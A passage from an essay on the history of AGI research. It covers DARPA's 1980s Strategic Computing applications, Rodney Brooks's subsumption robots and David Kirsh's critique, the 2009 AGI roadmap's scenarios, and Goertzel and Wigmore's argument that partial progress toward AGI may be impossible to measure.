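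An AGI project could therefore pass most of the Catechism without naming a customer, but it would fail Heilmeier's other question in 1975, which was who would pay for the work now. Finding a buyer shows only that somebody wants the result soon, whereas the Catechism's exams test whether the research is making progress. Heilmeier's favourite project, the first stealth aircraft, met both demands. Its designers knew which principle they were relying on, and they saved time by taking the flight controls from an existing fighter. Heilmeier acknowledged that computer science was different because it still needed new inventions and the work took longer.

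### Kahn's plan and Cooper's three applications

Robert Kahn, who had helped design the basic protocols of the internet, became head of IPTO in 1979 and worked to restore its budget for basic research. He thought computer chips, parallel computers (which use many processors at once) and AI were ready for rapid progress. In September 1982 he proposed a six-year programme costing between $648 million and $730 million.

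According to Roland and Shiman, Kahn wanted to make the software generic. Researchers would write one vision system, and engineers would then use it in any machine that needed to see. They would do the same for speech, language and some kinds of reasoning, and eventually combine these abilities in one system. Kahn later drew the programme as a pyramid, with chips at the bottom, new computers above them, AI above those, and military applications near the top. He expected progress to move up from the bottom, with only one or two specific applications getting very far in the first six years.

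Robert Cooper, DARPA's director from 1981, liked the plan but didn't think he could sell it. Members of Congress had told him that so much new money would need a clear and forceful proposal. Cooper wanted the plan to name military systems and give dates for them. Kahn compared this to asking Lewis and Clark, who crossed North America in 1804 and 1805, to describe what they would find before they set out. The comparison is a good one, but it also supports Cooper's position a little, because Lewis and Clark were trying to reach the Pacific and anyone could tell whether they had.

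In 1983, while Kahn was in hospital, Cooper asked Lynn Conway, a computer scientist new to IPTO, to rewrite the plan. The October version set requirements from the top of the pyramid down instead of from the bottom up. Three applications, one for each service, would determine what the AI had to do, and those tasks would determine what computers and chips it needed. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle, the Air Force a "pilot's associate" to advise the pilot in the cockpit, and the Navy a system for managing battles.

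The vehicle was to travel 50 kilometres across country at up to 60 kilometres an hour, inspect a target and report back. The planners estimated that its vision would require between 10 and 100 billion computer instructions a second. Machines of the usual design then managed 30 to 40 million, so the planners were counting on computers that were at least 250 times as fast and small enough to fit in the vehicle.

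Kahn first suggested an underwater vehicle. The Navy was already doing secret research on underwater navigation, so the planners moved the vehicle onto land and assigned it to the Army, which had no requirement for one. This strongly suggests that they chose the research before its use.

Congress approved the programme in December 1983, and DARPA spent an extra $1 billion on computing research over the next ten years. The applications appealed to Congress, but it also feared that Japan's Fifth Generation project would produce intelligent computers first, and Roland and Shiman think this fear did most to persuade it. Cooper used the fear "unabashedly", though he had visited Japan and thought its researchers were far behind. At a conference in 1985, one participant said the programme was already a success because they had the money.

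Some experts had doubts about the uses themselves. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software development for IBM's System/360 computers, and Robert Everett, who had worked on American air defence, served on a panel that reviewed the programme for the Pentagon. Both doubted that AI was as ready as the plan suggested. Everett thought the armed forces needed a better understanding of their problems more than they needed faster computers. Brooks complained that the plan favoured glamorous projects over feasible ones.

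### How the three applications fared

The battle-management work produced software the Navy could use. According to Good Science Project, a group that studies how to fund research well, developers set up a test room near the Pacific Fleet's headquarters at Pearl Harbor. They fed it the same data the headquarters received, but isolated it so that mistakes could do no harm. Naval officers tried each version and told the developers what was wrong with it. The first program, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped planners allocate them, arrived in June 1986. By 1987 the system could cut some jobs from fifteen hours to as little as 90 minutes.

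A related system went to sea in 1986 but was still too slow to work in real time. CMU helped build it, though most of its team had no security clearance and could not see the real data. They invented data that they hoped looked similar, delivered a new version of the system twice a year, and waited to hear whether it worked. The Navy also sent staff to Pittsburgh for long visits, and despite the secrecy the arrangement apparently worked well enough.

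The Air Force also wanted its system and did much of the planning. DARPA awarded $8.8 million to McDonnell Aircraft and $13.2 million to Lockheed, and each company agreed to pay half the development cost, hoping to win a contract for a new fighter. In a simulated flight in March 1988, Lockheed's system dealt with a stuck fuel valve, drew up a new mission plan and advised the pilot on how to evade an attack. The computing for the 30-minute flight took 180 minutes, which was acceptable for a first demonstration because the team expected faster computers.

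The system had other problems besides speed. Its several expert programs sometimes gave the pilot conflicting advice, and Lockheed's engineers had to devise a way to infer what the pilot was trying to do. They could not get the system to recognise certain manoeuvres or predict the aircraft's future positions relative to each other. By about 1991 it was clear that the associate would not go into service. Two Air Force managers wrote that year that the project had often needed technology that did not exist, and listed the gaps for other researchers to work on.

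The land vehicle did worst, although it passed its early tests. The aerospace company Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract in 1984, with an option for $6 million more. In May 1985 its vehicle followed an empty road for about 1,000 metres in 1,000 seconds. Later versions reached 20 kilometres an hour on a longer course with some obstacles, and in the summer of 1987 the vehicle found its own way around gullies, bushes and rocks.

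The timetable was part of the problem. Clinton Kelly, who ran the applications, had asked vision researchers what they could achieve and then, by his own account, "sort of added twenty percent". DARPA brought the first demonstration forward by six months and invited the press to watch some of the runs. Preparing for a demonstration could take half a year. Changes in light and shadow caused the vehicle to make errors. For one demonstration, the engineers used an obstacle-avoidance program that worked on the test road but failed in a car park.

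In November 1987 a panel reviewed the project. Takeo Kanade, a vision researcher at CMU, praised Martin's efforts but called the programme "too much demo-driven". He said the company spent much of its time shopping for existing techniques to put together for the next show. DARPA dropped the milestones and cancelled the whole project the following April, after spending more than $13 million on the first phase. The Army still had no use for it. One officer complained that the test vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, though the officer had misunderstood what it was for.

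A smaller project at CMU did better. Ronald Ohlander, who managed vision research at IPTO, had worried that Martin would be too busy with demonstrations to try new ideas, so he paid CMU to build another vehicle, the NavLab. DARPA set aside $1.2 million for the first two vehicles. The NavLab's researchers could begin with slow, accurate methods and wait for faster computers. In 1988 Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student, described a neural network that learned to steer from about 1,200 simulated images of roads. By 1990 it was ready for the Pennsylvania Turnpike, and in 1995 a vehicle with a later system drove itself for 98 per cent of the way from Washington to San Diego.

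### What naming the uses achieved

Most of the discipline came from the Navy, whose officers had a planning job that took fifteen hours and could see whether the computer shortened it. The land vehicle had a named use but no such user, so its engineers learned to work towards the demonstration instead. The pilot's associate fell between the two. The Air Force helped to design it and the project exposed real gaps in knowledge, but it did not produce a working product.

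Good Science Project defends the land vehicle as a way to advance vision research, and argues that it may have done more for the underlying technology than the other two applications combined. The argument has some merit, since CMU's researchers were also trying to drive a vehicle, and real roads exposed weaknesses they might have missed in the laboratory. But if the NavLab is the main evidence, it supports choosing a hard test problem and giving researchers time to work on it, not naming a military customer or fixing a public demonstration every few months.

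The applications probably helped the budget more than the research. Cooper believed he could not get the money without them, and Congress gave it to him, though nobody can separate their influence from that of Japan. The applications did not take money away from basic research, at least at first. According to the National Research Council, federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. Spending on basic research nearly doubled, from $44 million to $86 million, and DARPA's share of that rose from $22 million to $36 million. The division between basic and applied research was somewhat arbitrary, and civilian agencies supplied more than half of the increase in basic research, so Cooper's bargain explains only part of the growth.

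It is harder to say what Kahn's general design delivered. The clearest evidence would have been a single vision or language system that engineers could move from one application to another without rebuilding it. The Navy did use a language system that came out of the research lower in the pyramid, roughly as Kahn had hoped. It had a vocabulary of almost 5,000 words, but its developers had prepared it for the Navy's own way of speaking. In vision, Martin's engineers had hoped for one method for most situations, but began to suspect they would need many. Pomerleau's network was more promising because it learned from examples what other teams had tried to write down as rules, but it had only learned to follow roads.

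Most of the other benefits were by-products, including faster computers and a new generation of trained researchers. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved the machine intelligence it promised, because its parts did not connect as Kahn had intended. Its managers kept the parts that worked best and continued the programme under the name "high performance computing", with new goals such as modelling the weather.

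## Rodney Brooks's simple robots as a first step

While Martin Marietta was preparing its land vehicle for DARPA's demonstrations, Rodney Brooks, who had joined the MIT faculty in 1984, was building much smaller robots there, partly with DARPA's money. He hoped to reach human-level intelligence eventually, and he had a specific first step in mind. He would build a simple but complete creature, about as clever as an insect, that could manage by itself in an ordinary office. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) describes the plan as building "complete intelligent Creatures" incrementally, with later creatures keeping the abilities of earlier ones and adding new ones.

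Most researchers divided an intelligent machine into functions. One group worked on vision and another on planning, and the machine did nothing until somebody connected the pieces. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, divided it into behaviours instead, such as avoiding obstacles or following a wall. Each behaviour links sensors to motors and does something on its own, so his approach was meant to produce an intermediate result at every step. Brooks therefore rejected one of the main premises in the case for a general design, that the parts show little until they work together.

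### Three layers in a robot called Allen

Brooks called his method the subsumption architecture because each new layer of control subsumes the layers below it without replacing them. His first robot, Allen, measured distances with sonar and estimated how far it had travelled by odometry, which tracks the turning of the wheels.

The bottom layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away from an obstacle, and the force weakened with the square of the distance. For obstacles at distances *d*ᵢ in directions **u**ᵢ, the total push is

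**F** = −*k* Σ **u**ᵢ / *d*ᵢ²

where *k* is a constant. When the total was large enough, Allen moved in that direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it while it was rolling forward. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody came near, and then scurried away.

The middle layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it produced a random heading and added this to the push from the obstacles. Suppose the heading has a strength of 1 and points straight at a chair, whose push also has a strength of 1 at one metre. At two metres the chair's push is only a quarter, so Allen rolls forward. At one metre the two cancel, and Allen goes no closer. The combined heading overrode the bottom layer's own command to the motors, but the stopping reflex kept working as before.

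The top layer used the sonar to find distant places and steered Allen towards them. Its heading replaced the random one, and the program again added the push from the obstacles, so Allen often swerved off course. The top layer then used odometry to measure where the robot had gone and sent a correction, which did not require any information about why Allen had swerved.

None of the three layers contained a map of the room or a list of the objects in it. They affected each other only through a few connections, which let messages from a higher layer block or replace signals in a lower one. In later robots this effect lasted less than a tenth of a second unless the higher layer repeated the message, so if a higher layer stopped working, the lower ones took over again almost at once.

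Herbert, a more ambitious robot, wandered around offices taking empty drink cans from people's desks. The program that found a can lined the robot up with it but sent no message to the arm. The arm started moving when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the fingers closed when anything broke a beam of infrared light between them. Herbert would therefore take a can that someone handed to it, although nobody had written a program for that. Brooks's explanation was that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot can look again instead of remembering what it saw.

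Brooks objected to the traditional kinds of representation and to explicit goals, but he allowed partial models of the world. Many readers thought he was rejecting internal representations altogether, a criticism he called invalid in a passage quoted by *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective* (2020).

### The argument from evolution

Brooks needed both a first robot and a reason to expect that adding layers to a robot with insect-level intelligence would lead to human-level intelligence, and he gave two reasons.

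Brooks argued that intelligence has to rest on sensing and acting in the physical world, which he called the physical grounding hypothesis. In one AI problem, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and the programmer describes the scene in terms of boxes, bananas and which is above which. Brooks pointed out that a program deciding whether the bananas were rotten would need a completely different description. Researchers who wrote such descriptions by hand were assuming that computer vision would one day produce the same ones automatically. If it never did, these researchers had solved the wrong problem.

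His other reason was the timeline of evolution. By Brooks's dates, single cells appeared about 3.5 billion years ago and the first fish 550 million years ago. Humans arrived in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago and have been writing for less than 5,000 years. Because the later abilities took so little time to evolve, Brooks inferred that language, reasoning and expert knowledge "are all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". If so, building a good artificial insect would be most of the work of building a human-level intelligence.

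However, elapsed time is a doubtful measure of difficulty. Evolution has no goals, so language may have appeared late only because few animals would have gained much from it. Many kinds of animal have evolved legs and eyes, but only one has learned to write, which could just as well suggest that writing is the hard part.

Brooks considered another explanation for the same dates, that evolution sped up because symbols had emerged. If so, AI researchers could start with symbols without first building insect-level intelligence. He replied that mobile robots which relied on symbols performed worse than his own. This was good evidence about how to control a robot in 1990, but it did not show that a machine needs a body to reason. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that researchers who wanted to study complete agents in a real environment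 could put them in an operating system or a database, where experiments are inexpensive and require no motor repairs.

### Kirsh's objection

The philosopher and cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied to Brooks in the same issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence* that carried *Intelligence Without Representation*. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man* (1991), Kirsh interpreted Brooks's challenge as the claim that 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. He agreed that a startling amount of it needs none. People can do a jigsaw puzzle mostly by eye, for example, because the shape of a gap shows which piece fits and placing a correct piece never spoils a later move.

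Kirsh argued that this works only when what a creature can perceive now is enough to settle what it should do now. He listed five kinds of activity for which it often isn't:

- dealing with other agents, whose behaviour one has to predict
- preparing for things that are out of sight or in the future
- following advice or a recipe that somebody has stated in general terms
- solving problems, such as how much paper it will take to wrap a parcel
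- creative activity, including much of ordinary talk

Making tea for guests involves several of these. A robot like Herbert might pour and stir, but somebody has to work out how many cups to bring and how to stack the tray so that it stays steady on the way to the parlour. Kirsh thought a creature needs concepts to plan like this. For him, having a concept meant recognising what different things have in common and being able to combine that with other ideas, including ideas about things that have not happened. For example, someone who has heard that a friend broke both legs expects to see crutches, an expectation no sensor could have supplied.

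Kirsh also doubted that skills in one layer would transfer to new tasks. A robot that finds cans by looking for a streak of red and a shiny circle can't use that skill to find a coffee cup. Its designers can add a layer for cups and another for fly swatters, but it is the designers, not the robot, who recognize that all three are things to grasp. This is a serious problem for a starting point, because adding layers this way lets the robot do more tasks without making it better at acquiring new ones.

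Some of the robots did more than Kirsh had said they could. He had finished his reply in January 1988, before Brooks's student Maja Mataric built Toto. This robot recognised landmarks such as walls and corridors. Each new landmark activated its own small piece of the network, and links between neighbouring pieces formed a map that no central program controlled. At the push of a button, Toto could travel to a place it could not see, which is one simple case of acting on what is out of sight. But it could not have taken advice about a corridor it had never visited.

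When people objected that his robots could not do some task, Brooks replied that nobody complains that a medical program cannot climb mountains, and that it is unfair to say an elephant has no intelligence worth studying because it doesn't play chess. He admitted that this reply was awkward given his claim to have found the foundation of all intelligence, and he asked for the same patience that other researchers enjoyed. That is a reasonable answer to someone who only wants faster progress. But Kirsh had given a reason to think that the later abilities were different in kind from the earlier ones, and Brooks could offer only what he called "vague hopes" that either side's methods would generalise. He did name some problems to solve next, including how to make more than about a dozen behaviours cooperate. Herbert's arm used fifteen, but all for the single task of picking up a can.

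Kirsh did not prove that layers could never produce concepts, and he allowed that a machine might have concepts without containing any symbols that an engineer could point to. He also explained evolution's late acceleration differently. Language let people pass on what they had learned, which is much faster than waiting for genes to change. If language caused the acceleration, we can infer little from it about how easy language was to evolve.

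### The vacuum cleaner and the humanoid

Brooks had a use in mind quite early. In *Peer Review*, a blog post about his troubles with referees, he recalls that the first version of his philosophical argument suggested robot vacuum cleaners as a practical result. One referee called that paper "an extended, wandering complaint" that the world had not recognised the author as its saviour. Brooks removed the suggestion about vacuum cleaners but kept everything the referee disliked, and the revised paper became *Intelligence Without Representation*.

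The vacuum cleaner turned out to be right. In 1990 Brooks founded the company iRobot with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had written his undergraduate thesis on Genghis, a six-legged walking robot from Brooks's group. The company made PackBot, which soldiers used to search buildings and dispose of bombs, and in 2002 it began selling the Roomba. Brooks says that the subsumption architecture led directly to the Roomba. He also traces behaviour trees, which control the characters in most video games, back to it. In mid-2026 he put the number of cleaning robots the company had placed in homes at 55 million, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. (iRobot itself was bankrupt by December 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, but a company can fail for reasons that have nothing to do with its robots' intelligence.)

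In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks said he would keep testing his hypothesis with more independent and capable robots. In 1992 his group began building Cog, a humanoid. By his own evolutionary argument, this was a large jump. It skipped the step that most needed testing, from an insect to a slightly cleverer animal. Cog therefore could not show that insects were the right place to begin, whatever his group learned about human-shaped machines.

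Other researchers kept working on simple animals, and Brooks belonged to two of their communities. In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018) he judged that neither had achieved its early goals. Biologists knew every connection among the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, but nobody could simulate how they produce much of its behaviour. By then Brooks also criticized groups that said they were working on AGI. He complained that one company planned a single universal algorithm that would learn everything from its surroundings and a teacher, but had no idea how to build it. He wrote that Turing had proposed the same thing in 1948 and had at least made a few suggestions about how to build it.

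The Roomba shows why commercial success is poor evidence of a good starting point. People bought it because it cleaned floors, and it would have sold just as well if its design had contributed nothing to later robots. A better test is whether engineers could build the next, more capable robot by adding to it. In 2026 Brooks wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could get around an ordinary home with its steps and clutter. This resembles Laird and Wray's warning that a partial architecture may not extend to the abilities it lacks. Part of the problem is mechanical, since a Roomba has no legs. But in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks also still expected no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048, more than sixty years after Allen.

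### Language without a body

Language models learned to write and answer questions from text alone. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), Brooks says they had none of the grounding in the real world that everyone had expected them to need, and that the change disoriented most researchers, including him. In 1990, he had written that intelligence required such grounding.

Brooks could save the hypothesis by denying that language models are intelligent, and he sometimes comes close to doing so. In his January 2026 scorecard he says they have learned which words are likely to come next, not facts about the world. He once asked ChatGPT for help with some Apple software, and it gave him detailed instructions for using functions that did not exist. But in the same scorecard he credits the newer coding assistants with real progress. It is easy to tell when a program doesn't work,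 so their success at programming is hard to dismiss as merely sounding right. That success also supports Etzioni's view that software was a good enough environment to start in.

A defender of Brooks might say that the models' grounding came from the people who wrote their training text, all of whom had bodies. That may well be true, but it means that a machine can get the benefits of grounding without first working at the level of an insect. Language models support Kirsh's view more than Brooks's, though not entirely as Kirsh expected. They can follow a recipe or take advice, but their designers did not have to write the concepts in by hand.

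Brooks's claim that movement and touch are hard has held up much better. Several companies are training humanoid robots on videos of people doing chores. Brooks thinks the videos leave out the most important information, which is touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors that respond to light pressure. In an experiment he describes, a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she took about four times as long and dropped a match. Engineers have spent more than a century learning to record sound and pictures, but they have no comparable way to record touch. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told The Robot Report that picking up a glass is still extremely difficult for a robot, and described a "100,000-year data gap" between the text available to chatbots and the physical data available to robots.

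Brooks's forecast that robot hands will remain "pathetic" beyond 2036 warrants caution. He was wrong about whether language could be learned from records without direct experience, and he may be wrong about hands for the same reason. He also co-founded Robust.AI, which makes wheeled warehouse robots and competes with humanoid companies for investors. But he understands the appeal of humanoids firsthand, having made much the same case for them in talks in 1998 that the companies make now. His business partner Anthony Jules told Deccan Herald that the present craze is "kind of his fault".

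Brooks's account of skill has also moved a little towards Kirsh's. Many companies train robots to go directly from sensor readings to the next action, which is roughly how his robot Allen worked. Brooks now suspects that people handling objects follow a plan and use touch to adjust it as they go.

The evolutionary argument was right that perception and movement would be harder to engineer than many kinds of reasoning, but wrong that researchers had to master them first, and mastering a few of them did not make the rest easy. If a funder in 1990 had insisted on a clear starting point, Brooks's work would have been an excellent candidate, but it would have led to a very good vacuum cleaner rather than AGI. Brooks now sees the best prospects in narrower machines. In January 2026 he suggested that robot dexterity "may turn out to be special purpose", and recommended that engineers build separate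 grippers for fruit, clothing and small mechanical parts.

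## The AGI roadmap of 2009 and the OpenCog project

In October 2009 a group of AGI researchers met at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville to draw a roadmap for their field. Brooks had known which machine he wanted to build first, but these researchers found that they had no such machine in common. Adams and colleagues, who published the group's work in 2012, explain that a technology roadmap normally shows the milestones between a known starting point and a desired result. The group began with neither a well-defined starting point nor an agreed result, a problem they thought had recurred throughout the history of AI.

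The researchers wanted a roadmap because they could not compare their work, and this time no funder was pressing them for one. There were nearly as many architectures as people designing them, and almost every project that used a robot or a simulated body had made its own, in a form nobody else could reuse. The group thought the lack of a common framework was the greatest obstacle to progress, apart from the technical difficulties.

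### Nilsson's employment test

The group took its target from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI. In 2005 he had proposed replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", which a machine would pass if it could do the jobs people are paid to do. A Foresight Institute post lists some of the jobs he had in mind, including dishwasher, paralegal, roofer's helper and marriage counsellor. Researchers could measure progress by the fraction of these jobs that machines did acceptably. Nilsson expected colleagues to complain that the test was far too difficult, and asked what they thought "human-level" meant.

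MIRI preferred this test to the others it considered. It notes that Nilsson later relaxed the test to require only that machines be able to do the jobs, whether or not anyone employs them. One of his reasons was that many of today's jobs will disappear, as buggy-whip making did. MIRI suggested setting a vocational exam for each job on an agreed list, though it doubted that any single person could pass them all.

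The employment test is a good answer to people who ask what AGI would be for, because it covers thousands of uses that somebody already pays for. But it does not specify which use comes first, and engineers could raise the fraction of jobs that machines can do by building a separate machine for each one. Nilsson argued instead for a general system that people could teach to do any of the jobs, and for beginning with one that had "minimal, although extensive, built-in capabilities". This is the same idea as Turing's child machine. He said that the built-in abilities must include improving through learning, "along with many other abilities", and a designer would need to know which ones.

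The field still has no agreed target. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or named a test, and that no test for AGI is generally accepted.

### Starting from a newborn

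The group found the starting point harder to settle than the target, because existing approaches to AGI all assumed different ones. Its members chose to follow human development from birth to adulthood, and drew a map with two axes taken from the psychologists Jean Piaget and Lev Vygotsky. The first axis follows Piaget's stages. Infants learn to grasp things and look for hidden objects, and from about two they can remember, draw and speak, but their thinking is not very logical. Schoolchildren can reason about classes and numbers, and adolescents about things that have not happened. The second axis follows Vygotsky, who emphasised what children get from other people. Children think aloud before they think silently, do with a teacher's help what they cannot yet do alone, and take over tools such as books and calculators from their culture. Full human-level intelligence is at the far end of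 both axes.

Childhood is a useful guide because it leads to general intelligence and psychologists already have tests for each age. But nobody in 2009 knew how to build a machine with a newborn's abilities, so the guide didn't tell researchers how to begin. A machine that passes a two-year-old's tests will also go on to pass a six-year-old's only if it passed the earlier ones in something like the way a child does. Researchers had reason not to assume it would, since chess programs had beaten strong human players without playing the way people do.

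The group also listed 14 broad areas of human ability, such as memory, social interaction, planning and the use of tools, but refused to say which should come first. Psychologists have theories about the order in which children acquire these abilities, but AGI researchers pursued them in very different orders. People working on developmental robotics or deep learning usually began with perception and movement, while people who used logic began with language and inference and left perception for later. Any official order would have favoured one camp, and the group thought this would damage the cooperation the field badly needed. It also doubted that a competition could ever cover the whole roadmap, because the organisers would have to decide which tasks mattered most or came first.

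Leaving the order of research open was sensible diplomacy, and it may also have prevented a mistake. If the group had followed the order in which children develop, it would have put seeing and moving before language, and language models later made a lot of progress without either. But the roadmap would have been little help to a funder deciding what to pay for first, because it left out the order, which the experts disagreed about.

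### The scenarios

In place of an ordered list, the group offered scenarios, each of which combines an environment with tasks to perform in it. Adams and colleagues count seven, though they describe them under six headings:

- **Video games.** The machine learns to play many different games, including some its developers have never seen, from the picture, the sound and the score.
- **Preschool.** A robot, or a character in a virtual world, learns among blocks, balls and teachers.
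- **Reading.** The machine works through the reading curriculum of a primary school and takes the children's tests.
- **Stories and scenes.** It watches a film and retells it in words, or reads a story and retells it as a film.
- **School.** It attends a high school class.
- **Coffee.** It makes a cup of coffee in a stranger's house.

The coffee scenario comes from Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, who said in 2007 that he doubted any robot would ever do this. The robot starts at the front door of an ordinary house. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of robots. The robot has to ring or knock, explain itself and wait to be invited in. Then it has to find the kitchen, the coffee and the equipment, make the coffee the way the householder likes it, and serve it in another room without bumping into furniture or pets.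 It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically. It should also cope with incomplete equipment, for example by knowing that a percolator needs its top but a drip pot does not.

Adams and colleagues thought a ten-year-old could pass this test in most homes after a week's practice. They also thought it would be extremely hard to cheat on, because programming a robot for every kitchen would cost more than building one that could learn. If Brooks was right in 2026 that no robot could yet get around an ordinary home, then no robot could yet pass the test.

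In the school scenario, the machine appears on a big screen in a real classroom, as a figure in a simple virtual copy of the room. Recording equipment turns the speech and gestures of the teacher and the other students into symbols, so the machine does not need to see or hear. If the software for this is not good enough, hidden people do it, and the students are not supposed to know. The machine reads the same textbooks as everyone else. Its examiners consider its marks, how it solves problems, what the other students say about it in surveys, and whether its presence affects how well they learn.

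The hidden people let researchers study reasoning and social understanding without waiting for others to finish computer vision. Many groups can then work at once, which was the purpose of the roadmap. But this approach is also open to Brooks's complaint about the monkey and the bananas, since a camera may never supply the tidy symbols that a human helper does.

Adams and colleagues suggested a rough way to judge progress. A system that did well on tasks covering a quarter of the abilities, in several scenarios, would count as interesting. At half, its makers could claim very substantial progress, and at 90 per cent they would be close to the goal. The group saw that a developer might score well by combining many narrow programs with a switch that chose between them. They hoped to discourage this by including tasks that required learning, and by using any preschool or textbook rather than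 one the developers had seen in advance.

### Laird and Wray's warning

The bundle of narrow programs is a fairly obvious way to get a misleading score. John Laird and Robert Wray had pointed out a less obvious one, which affects honest projects too. Their *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI* (2010) listed things that an architecture for human-level intelligence must do, such as take on new tasks without reprogramming and hold beliefs that do not depend on what it currently perceives, which is roughly what Kirsh had found missing in Brooks's robots. Laird and Wray thought that every item was necessary but not that the whole list was enough, so a system might meet every requirement and still fall short of human-level intelligence.

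Their warning that a partial architecture may not extend to the remaining requirements also covers the danger that adding a new ability may spoil an old one. Suppose a team stores everything its machine knows as carefully written logical statements, and the machine reasons well about things it cannot see. The team then wants the machine to learn continuously from a camera, but can achieve this only by replacing the statements with something much vaguer, in which the old reasoning no longer works. The team has to start again, even though its machine had met half the requirements.

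The roadmap group took up a different challenge from the same paper, finding tasks that exercise all the requirements together, and left this one to individual projects. That was reasonable in one way, since only people with a particular architecture can show that it extends, but it meant the group didn't address the hardest part of finding a starting point. The warning also makes the 50 per cent mark hard to interpret, because a system that covers half the abilities may be halfway to AGI or may have an architecture that can't be extended to the rest.

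### Cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, one of the roadmap's twelve authors, had already written in a blog post, *AGI Intelligence Testing* (2008), that judging incremental progress was "a much subtler matter" than recognising a finished AGI, and had proposed a set of preschool tests. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), Goertzel and Wigmore suggested that good tests of partial progress might be impossible to find.

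Their explanation begins with cognitive synergy, the hypothesis that human-level intelligence depends on several components helping one another. They imagine a machine that has human-level intelligence with all ten of its components, is badly impaired with eight, and may hardly be able to do anything with six or seven. They don't claim to have a real list of ten, and they suspect quite different combinations would also work.

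This alone does not rule out intermediate tests, since a badly impaired machine might still do better than any other machine. So Goertzel and Wigmore add the stronger supposition that, for any given task, engineers can build something much simpler than six of the ten components that does the task much better. They call this *tricky* cognitive synergy. The supposition is plausible because a component that has to cooperate with nine others needs a flexibility that a stand-alone program doesn't. In their own work on OpenCog, Goertzel's open-source AGI project, they had found that fitting a program tightly together with the others usually took more effort than preparing a similar one to run by itself.

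Suppose the test is to answer questions about a story. A team with six of its ten components loses to a small program written just for that task. The judges conclude that the team is getting nowhere, although it may be more than halfway to AGI. The same thing happens whichever task they choose. Goertzel and Wigmore therefore advise researchers not to worry much about "compelling intermediary results", since two-thirds of an AGI may be no more useful than two-thirds of a brain. They admit they have proved nothing, and say they would celebrate if anyone found a good measure of progress.

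This is a better reason for patience than the ones Licklider and Kahn gave DARPA. They said that large advances take time, whereas Goertzel and Wigmore explain why there might be no visible results in the meantime.

### A toy calculation

The strength of the argument depends on how abilities combine. A toy model, which Goertzel and Wigmore did not use, gives each of the ten components a quality between 0 and 1. If the ability of the whole machine is the average of these qualities, ten components at 0.8 give 0.8. If it is their product, so that a weakness in one component holds back all the others, they give 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

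| Quality of each component | Whole, if abilities average | Whole, if abilities multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If a system's overall ability is the product of its components' abilities, a team whose components all start at 0.5 and improve by 0.1 a year will have very little to show after three years but will succeed completely after five. A sponsor who cancelled the project in the third year would be making a serious mistake.

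But a second team might have nine perfect components and a tenth that will never get above 0.1. Its machine will score 0.1 this year and every year after. A sponsor who sees only the scores cannot tell this team from the first one in its third year. Synergy would explain why a good project has no results, but the director of a hopeless project can give the same explanation. A sponsor who accepts it from one team has no obvious reason to reject it from any other.

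The comparison with a brain helps less than it seems to, because patients who have lost part of the system still have abilities that can be tested. Tom Michael, who worked in neuropsychological assessment, commented under the post that he liked the idea of synergy, since abilities such as planning depend on several processes working together. But he added that psychologists can measure quite reliably whether a brain injury has left someone with a planning problem, even if they can't tell which process is at fault.

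Children are a bigger difficulty for the idea that abilities multiply. A two-year-old is far behind an adult in nearly all of the roadmap's 14 areas, so if the idea were right she ought to be almost helpless. Yet she can find a hidden toy, ask for a biscuit and get her own way. Goertzel might answer that a child has all her components from the beginning and they only need to mature. That may be right, but it suggests that AGI researchers should build a crude version of the whole machine first, and then other people could measure its progress after all.

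### Replies to Goertzel and Wigmore

Richard Loosemore, another AGI researcher, agreed in the comments that intelligence was tricky and thought the problem went deeper. Developers hope to improve a system's behaviour through small changes to its design. Loosemore argued that if intelligence is tricky, even slightly better behaviour may need a completely different design, which they may never find. They could keep adjusting the system without improving it or knowing why their changes fail. He proposed staying as close as possible to the design of the human mind, because evolution had already found, by trial and error, designs in which small changes lead to small improvements. Goertzel was more confident that careful analysis could find a workable design.

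Loosemore's account turns the argument against the people who made it, because engineers, as well as sponsors, need intermediate results. Without them, a team can't tell whether its latest change was an improvement, however patient its sponsor is.

Several readers suggested better tests. Loosemore wanted to see a machine's whole history of learning. A robot that could make coffee would impress him only if it had also learned its earlier skills. Goertzel replied that someone could cheat by programming in all the skills at the start and revealing them gradually. Russell Wallace thought that any single test was little use, because the "G" in AGI stands for general, and recommended a large collection of tasks. Goertzel pointed out that the winner would then depend on how the judges weighted the tasks. An anonymous commenter proposed giving the system narrow problems that its programmers had not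 worked on and counting how many it could solve.

Goertzel came close to accepting this last suggestion. He described a test in which judges give several systems a varied set of unannounced tasks and watch the systems learn. He thought narrow programs, and bundles of them, might fail it. He predicted that most AGI programs would do very badly at it until they reached a critical level of completeness, then improve in one large jump, and then make steady progress.

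### What would tell a slow project from a hopeless one

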